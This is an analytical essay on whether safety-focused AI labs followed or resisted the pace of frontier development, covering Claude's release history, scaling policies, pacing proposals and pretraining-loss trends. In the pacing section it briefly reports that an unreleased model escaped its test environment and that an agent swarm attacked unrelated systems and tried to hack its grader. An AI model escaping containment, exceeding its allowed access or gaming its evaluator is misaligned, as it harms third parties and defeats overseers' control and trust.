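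The view also implies that when a leading safety-focused lab slows down or holds back a model, its rivals should feel less pressure and slow down too. If such labs only follow the pace, or resist it without changing it, their rivals should instead carry on and take the lead.

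## The view that safety-focused labs followed the pace

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but released it only after rivals had released theirs. For the next year, every model Anthropic sold was weaker than GPT-4. On this record, the most clearly safety-focused of the leading labs followed a pace set by others. The view does not apply to OpenAI, which moved first, so people who count OpenAI as safety-focused can accept it only for the other labs.

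### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments", as it wrote in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had since begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Six days later, Anthropic opened Claude to businesses. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day, so Claude was behind the frontier from the start.

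Anthropic also said it wanted a powerful model for safety research, though it did not plan to sell it. It expected some dangers to appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods to work only on large models. One such method was Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. A lab far behind the frontier could not do this research well, but a lab that released frontier models might speed up the spread of dangerous technology. Keeping Claude in-house let Anthropic's researchers study a strong model without giving competitors a product to respond to.

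Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (2024) that Amodei decided not to release Claude in summer 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, when Anthropic had roughly 50 staff. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, but it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if they do. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he said Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic felt free to release Claude once another company had set off the arms race. He thought the world had "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

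Delaying Claude's release probably postponed the AI race by less time than Anthropic lost. If Claude had come out in late August 2022 and caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, the race would have started about three months earlier. The rest of Anthropic's delay came after ChatGPT's launch, when the race had already started. A chatbot from a little-known start-up might also have attracted less attention than one from OpenAI.

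Claude may have influenced OpenAI even though Anthropic held back its release. In the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader suspected, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another replied that Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still shown restraint. The reports that OpenAI's executives feared rival chatbots make some influence plausible, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude.

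Anthropic may also have had a financial reason to release Claude when it did. A commenter on *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that the first limited deployment came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and about a month before Google invested $300 million. This is compatible with the explanation about the narrowing gap, since ChatGPT had reduced the harm of releasing Claude and given Anthropic more to lose by waiting.

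### Staying just behind

Dario Amodei's public statements suggested that Anthropic meant to stay near the front without leading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build far bigger models than other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, he said Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration that happened late last year" and that it did a lot of things to stay on the frontier only after that acceleration.

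Some people heard a firmer version in private. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post by Zach Stein-Perlman, reported that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly got the same impression.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern described the policy in more detail, based on a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones. It would wait for another company to raise the standard and then catch up. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted that description.

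None of this was a firm public promise. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That statement expresses a wish and explains a policy on publishing research, not on releasing models. One employee remembered that the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models, with no rule against advancing the state of the art. Stein-Perlman, who was disappointed in Anthropic, agreed that staying behind was never "a hard public commitment".

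In its 2023 pitch to investors for about a billion dollars, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That was hard to reconcile with a plan to stay behind. Gwern thought the two could be consistent, because a lab can build a large lead internally without releasing its best model. Others thought investors were unlikely to pay billions for a company that planned to sell inferior products. Both readings are possible, but only the second explains why Anthropic would let people privately believe it planned to stay behind without ever putting that in writing.

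Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, made releases depend on the company's own safeguards. Its earlier intention to stay behind rivals would have allowed it to release a model once a competitor had released something similar. The framework was stricter about dangerous models, since a competitor's release of one did not justify releasing another, but it allowed Anthropic to move ahead of its rivals with any model it considered safe enough. Anthropic did not say clearly whether the new policy replaced the earlier intention.

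### The argument over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and announced that Opus, the largest version, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". Critics said that Anthropic had either exaggerated Opus's performance or released a model more capable than its competitors', which it had led people to believe it would not do.

Opus seemed to cross the line most clearly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. It got about 50% right, or 59% with a more generous method, while people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% to 75%. But Anthropic's main comparison used an older version of GPT-4, and the company acknowledged in a footnote that the newer GPT-4 Turbo did better. GPT-4 Turbo also beat Opus on a set of 267 word puzzles, by 31.0 to 27.3.

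One defender initially wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it for a full day, they found it noticeably better than GPT-4 at coding and mathematical reasoning, and concluded that it did advance the frontier "at least a little". Opus also narrowly passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, which GPT-4 had led for almost a year. The dispute was therefore largely about what counted as "meaningfully" advancing the frontier.

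Even a small lead counts against the view that Anthropic followed the pace. OpenAI had not released a new generation for a year, and a strict follower would have waited for it, but Anthropic went ahead.

*Anthropic AI made the right call*, an essay on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's release could slow the field by making OpenAI less profitable. In its hypothetical example, investors who would have given X billion dollars to OpenAI might instead give X/3 billion each to OpenAI and Anthropic, so total investment would fall by a third. The argument fails if a second strong lab convinces investors that the whole market is larger, and critics doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money.

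The second defence came from an Anthropic employee, who attributed the supposed promise to "an honest miscommunication" that had grown as people repeated it. The employee had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them say it. A critic answered that another staff member had called the idea widespread inside the company in 2022, though the two disagreed about what that person had meant. It would also be odd for Moskovitz and Gwern, who spoke to Amodei separately, to have misunderstood him in nearly the same way.

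Most of the critics cared more about honesty than about the model. In an informal poll, most respondents did not think releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. They worried about whether they could rely on Anthropic's other voluntary commitments if it let people believe in this one and then ignored it.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and what was left of the policy

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it much harder to deny that Anthropic was advancing the frontier. Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024 and said it surpassed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched a month earlier (Goldman, 2024, *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*). In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Willison (2024) thought the model was probably the best language model available. It also cost $3 per million input tokens (word fragments), against $5 for GPT-4o and $15 for Claude 3 Opus.

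Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that the new model scored 90.8% on a chart-reading test, compared with 85.7% for GPT-4o. It also solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38% for Opus. The coding test compared only Anthropic's own models, so it shows how fast the company was improving but not whether it had passed OpenAI.

In *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Mowshowitz (2024) had "no doubt" that the model advanced the frontier. By then, Anthropic's employees consistently said that the company had never promised not to advance it, although it considered the effect on the frontier and had held back the first Claude for that reason. Mowshowitz investigated and concluded that Anthropic had broken no hard commitment but had been willing to let people form an impression of its plans and then act against it. That seems fair, because a company that benefits from a mistaken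 impression has some duty to correct it, even if a private impression is weaker than a promise.

After June 2024, the framework's limits were almost all that remained of the policy. Anthropic told someone who asked that it had no rule against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the framework too, and Futurism quoted Kaplan's explanation that "unilateral commitments" made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In that respect Anthropic was still following its rivals' pace, because it cited their speed as a reason not to slow down.

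### DeepMind

DeepMind also moved after other labs. It had no public chatbot when ChatGPT came out, and Google's code red then drew it into product work. It later merged with Google Brain, and the combined lab released Gemini almost nine months after GPT-4 came out.

DeepMind had much less choice than Anthropic because Google owned it and was defending its search business. The timing therefore reflects Google's priorities more than DeepMind's. DeepMind did follow in 2023, but there is no evidence that it meant to stay in second place once it was building products, and by March 2025 Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model in the world. Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have followed deliberately for a time.

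### How a follower can speed up a race

The main objection to this view is that a lab can speed up a race it did not start. Amodei made a similar point about Google in the August 2023 interview, saying that its reaction to ChatGPT might be ten times more important than anything else. Google moved second, but its response turned one company's successful product into a contest between several companies. If Google bears some responsibility for that contest, moving second does not excuse Anthropic either.

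A close follower also leaves the leader less time for testing. A company that is twelve months ahead can spend three extra months on testing and still be nine months ahead, but a company with a two-month lead would end up a month behind. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post, considered whether a smaller lead would make OpenAI invest less in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The post argued that OpenAI was unlikely to move its existing alignment researchers to capabilities work, because their skills and motives differed from those of capabilities researchers. But OpenAI had not yet allocated its future chips and staff, and might give more of them to safety if it had a larger lead. The post added that Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to force drastic changes.

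Gwern suggested that a close follower might instead discourage competition. If two leading labs each kept better models in reserve, they could release those models or cut their prices after a newcomer had spent $10 billion to catch up. That risk might lead other companies to give up. That has not happened so far, as xAI, Meta and several Chinese labs have continued to release frontier models.

Mowshowitz found it implausible that Anthropic had no effect on the speed of the race, but reasonably plausible that the effect was small, and more plausible as the number of competitors grew. OpenAI might already have been going as fast as it could. Google had opened Gemini Ultra to the public in February 2024, a month before Claude 3, so OpenAI would have had a close competitor even if Anthropic had waited.

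## The view that safety-focused labs resisted the pace

Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted limits that a company interested only in speed would have avoided. Anthropic kept its first chatbot in-house for months, and in 2023 it promised in writing to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. In 2026 both companies asked for rules that would slow their own work. People who think these labs resisted the pace cite those choices and argue that the labs could not do more alone because competitors would have overtaken them.

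### Race to the top

Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for its claim that a careful leading company draws rivals toward safer practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's fullest account of the idea, argues that other companies can copy Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them. It also argues that responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices to hire well, and that detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

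Amodei gave the most detail about recruiting. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular practice. When they accept, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compared this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to coordinate it.

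Amodei did not name a practice or a company, so outsiders cannot check the story. Mowshowitz liked the mechanism but worried that candidates might praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then be misled about how much the practice matters to recruits.

Public examples suggest that rivals copy Anthropic's commitments, though it is less clear that recruiting is the reason. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman responded, "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). But Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so he may already have been considering the idea. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's first one, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, but the British government had also been asking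 companies for such policies.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a low degree of autonomy. Each level required its own security and release safeguards. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

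Anthropic revised this policy several times, and OpenAI rewrote its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The two companies' policies allowed for rivals' behaviour in different ways.

| Policy | What the company had to do | What a rival's conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until the safeguards for the model's level were ready | Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments |
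| Anthropic, October 2024 | Have stronger safeguards in place for models that passed set capability thresholds | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and seriously endangered the world |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have safeguards before releasing a model of "High" capability, and during development for "Critical" capability | OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
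| Anthropic, February 2026 | Publish safety goals and regular risk reports | Anthropic would delay development if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as competitors behave worse, because a second dangerous system adds less risk than the first. The condition about safeguards prevents OpenAI from lowering its own to a careless rival's level, but it could still lower them part of the way in response. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

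Anthropic went further in 2026 by dropping its general promise to pause. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the company said that if it slowed down alone, less careful labs would take the lead and everyone would be less safe. Trent, a blogger hostile to the company, took this to mean that Anthropic would keep racing and ask the state to make the race look like a safety programme.

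Anthropic's reason is serious, but it applied just as well in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead. The original promise was valuable because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else. It also probably did some good, since it gave Anthropic a deadline for building the level 3 safeguards that it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But Anthropic never had to stop under the policy, and it withdrew the promise in the year when AI began to speed up its research dramatically. In CSET's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands, which is convincing only if breaking the commitment would seriously hurt the company. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing on record, so investors do not seem to have penalized it much.

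### From the pause letter to pacing

The public letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if labs refused. In April, Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

Amodei was still against slowing down in January 2026, when he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. By June his position on regulation had begun to shift. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the transparency laws and export controls Anthropic had been seeking were no longer enough.

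Also in June, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Some readers took this as an invitation to stop Anthropic, provided that all other developers could be stopped too.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's Kaplan; and Schulman, who had pushed for ChatGPT's early launch and now worked at the AI company Thinking Machines. Staff at Google and Meta also signed,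 according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), published the day the appeal launched. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Amodei called for a general slowdown in September, for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more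 capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He defended his change of mind by comparing alignment research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and by calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

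This explains why alignment researchers might have gained little from a pause in 2023, but it is a weaker reason for having put off everything else. The letter's signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit, and wanted developers to work with lawmakers on regulation. Neither required more powerful models, and Amodei asked for much the same three years later. Even if nobody knew in 2023 which rules would be needed, as he could reply, governments could have used the time to hire and train inspectors.

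He did not adopt the letter's remedy either, and still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman similarly says that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### What the labs promised and what they asked for

Amodei's two essays combine steps that Anthropic would take by itself with much larger ones that it wanted governments or other companies to take.

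| Proposal | What Anthropic committed to | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders, with work under way by November | A law requiring the same of every frontier company |
| Testing | – | Risk assessments whenever a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model, mandatory outside tests, and a government power to block models |
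| Speed limit on AI improving AI | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen |
| Pacing capabilities | A delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run | A legal bar on models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security |
| Coordination among democracies | – | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
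| Coordination with China | – | Talks on AI safety, while keeping export controls |

Embedded evaluators come first because other companies have no reason to trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. The evaluators would verify that a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors have power only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also expected that evaluators, paid a fraction of what Anthropic's employees earn, would either apply for jobs there or be outmatched.

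This objection applies strongly to evaluators whom Anthropic can dismiss, but less to the law that Amodei also wants. The voluntary arrangements have already produced at least one awkward finding. The November estimate that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that the company had invited to review its internal data (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

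Coordination among democracies needs government involvement because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. Trent called an agreement on how fast companies may improve their products "a cartel with a chaplain". Cartels normally restrict supply to raise prices, and a joint slowdown might have the same effect even if everyone's motives were good. Government approval would make the agreement legal but would not remove that effect.

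Amodei also wants more time than the American lead provides. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gaining a year or two would require China to slow down too or the US to widen its lead, which is why he asks for both talks and export controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

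### The 14-day wait

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for years for simpler tasks, such as writing code to filter data, so a ban on all AI assistance would be impractical. A waiting period instead keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for a fixed time.

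Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to a point of no return, six waits would delay it by only 84 days. He generously assumed that no progress happened during the waits.

In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose it lets them work twice as fast as they could unaided, and the new model would let them work three times as fast. In a 14-day wait, they would do 28 days' worth of unaided research, which would have taken 9⅓ days with the new model. Each wait therefore delays research by less than five days, and six waits delay it by 28 days instead of 84.

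Lifland's group used a more detailed model and got results of similar magnitude. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland called the short wait "non-negligible" and thought it would also be useful practice.

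### Shared limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI made a different proposal on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should compare their progress by pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's own measurements as a first step. He expected further transformative capabilities when the loss fell to between about 0.68 and 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit for the loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor AI much better, for instance by finding a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

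Publishing the figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage because it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The limit was only a request, and OpenAI did not promise to observe one alone.

A fair limit would also need a common measure. Models read text as tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so the second seems much closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

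Labs might be able to cheat a limit on how low pre-training perplexity may fall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Labs could also continue later stages of training under the limit, and they could save up better pre-training methods to use all at once if it ended. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal because it would slow progress for a while and outsiders could improve the standard over time.

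In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to publish its figures too. Anthropic preferred limits based on capability tests but had not named a specific test.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, added a broader request. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, replied sarcastically, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

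### The dispute over motives

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf also thinks that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that it could revise any that got in its way. Trent argued that audits and reporting rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers, and that a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic but fatal for a start-up. But a law that applied only to training runs above that amount would spare most start-ups. The companies most at risk would be challengers big enough to be covered but much smaller than Anthropic.

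Some of Amodei's requests are hard to explain as self-protection. He opposed letting companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with a new AI law. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, he also wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company using regulation to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both points.

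The timing fits this view less well. Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic raised $81 billion, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It announced the training delay 11 days later, too late for the news to lower the price of the shares it had sold. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have contributed, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the delay to cost the company much.

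Anthropic has made other sacrifices. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Such researchers are scarce, so reassigning them is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay. The sacrifice is still limited, and both Anthropic and OpenAI went on releasing new models during the autumn.

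Häggström objected that Amodei would adopt the longer waits only if competitors had to do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's answer, which it also gave when it dropped its promise to pause, is that stopping alone would put less careful companies ahead.

Whether Anthropic should stop developing frontier AI depends partly on how dangerous AI would be in its hands. If catastrophe is almost certain whoever leads, Anthropic can hardly make things worse by stopping. If the risk is 10% with Anthropic in the lead and 15% with a rival in the lead, stopping unilaterally adds five percentage points unless it also slows the field enough to offset the increase. Anthropic's case for continuing therefore requires both that it is safer than its rivals and that they would reach the same capabilities almost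 as soon without it.

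## The view that computing power, money and new training methods set the pace

On this view, labs release models faster because they have more chips, more money and better training methods than in 2022, and because AI now does some of the work of building AI. ChatGPT and Google's code red affected who released what and when, but the field would have sped up without them. Similarly, if rivals would reach the same capabilities almost as soon without Anthropic, then one company's caution or ambition cannot explain much of the speed.

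### How each cause shortens the release interval

More computing power lets a lab work on several models at once. Suppose a model takes six months to train and test. A lab with enough chips for one model at a time can release one every six months. A lab with enough chips for three can stagger their start dates and release one every two months, even though each still takes six months.

Training models with less computing power has a similar effect. A lab that can use 10^27 arithmetic operations a year on final training runs can train one model that needs all of them, or ten that need 10^26 each. Anthropic seems closer to the second case. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*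 (2026), McCandlish added that many took far fewer. Such models may fall below the threshold in California's law.

Kaplan thinks better algorithms have been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it beyond the final training run, for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material generated by AI models). A fairly cheap final run can therefore depend on a very expensive research programme.

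Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured improvements in pretraining by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

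The largest models tested used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think better designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure.

Reinforcement learning lets a lab improve and re-release an existing base model without waiting for another pretraining run. AI assistants let the same staff try more ideas in a week. Investors pay for the chips and salaries and expect revenue to grow in return. Most AI traffic on Vercel's service goes to models less than two months old, so a lab that stopped releasing models would probably soon lose income.

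### Several releases from one base model

Kaplan's December article has the best evidence that labs can release much stronger models without better pretraining. He compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
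| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

Each lab measures loss on its own data, so Claude's lower figures do not mean that Claude predicts text better than OpenAI's models. Within each company, though, scores rose by 10 to 22 points while loss hardly changed. Conversely, of the four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had the best base model but scored 12 points below o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

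The same pattern appears in Epoch AI's public data as in Anthropic's version of the index. In Epoch's data, the three Sonnets scored 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6. GPT-4o scored 128.3, o1 142.3 and o3 146.8, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.2. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) do not overlap. When Epoch launched its index, a model that scored five points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long. By that rule, o3 could handle tasks about 13 times as long as GPT-4o, with almost no improvement in pretraining loss.

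Two separate pretraining runs could reach the same loss, so equal losses do not prove that the models share a base model. Either way, the gains did not come from better text prediction. The Sonnet models came out 124 and 125 days apart, which would be harder to do if each one needed a larger and better pretraining run. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

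Kaplan's chart also includes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Fable 5.2, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), scored 179.4, so Anthropic already had a stronger model two months before that release. METR found that Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year (quoted in dprkay, *dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). At that rate, the best internal model was almost three months ahead of the best public one. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

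These unreleased models are a problem for the strongest form of the view. Computing power and training methods limit what a lab can release, but a lab that has already built a better model still chooses when to release it.

### Faster capability growth since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

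Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch estimates all three jointly from all the results it has, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Every model needs at least four benchmark results. Developers can inflate a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks.

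Epoch found that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. The size of the change is uncertain because the early scores, and therefore the earlier growth rate, are imprecise. GPT-4's score at its March 2023 release, for example, has a range of about 115 to 133. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

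METR originally estimated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every seven months. It has since put the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. At the faster rate, a model released 29 days after its predecessor could handle tasks about 21% longer, twice the gain that Segreto calculated.

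Training methods are a good explanation for the 2024 acceleration, but Epoch AI could not single out one method as the cause. Within a few months, labs began to use more reinforcement learning, devote more computing power to each answer, and train models to write out their reasoning. WeirdML was the only measure on which progress did not speed up, and Epoch suggested this was because labs had not focused their reinforcement learning on tests with such tight limits. If chips or money alone had caused the acceleration, progress on WeirdML would probably have sped up too.

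The acceleration varied by lab. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, broke the trend down by company and found that the 2024 change came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models, roughly doubled its rate of improvement and took the lead. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same change in training at different times.

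### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

After years of little change, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the results OpenAI had published for 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which was kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model, and estimated from the data where the lines met. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

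Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143, a drop that would have taken six and a half years at the old rate but takes 11 months at the new one. Perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, fell from 2.47 to 2.14.

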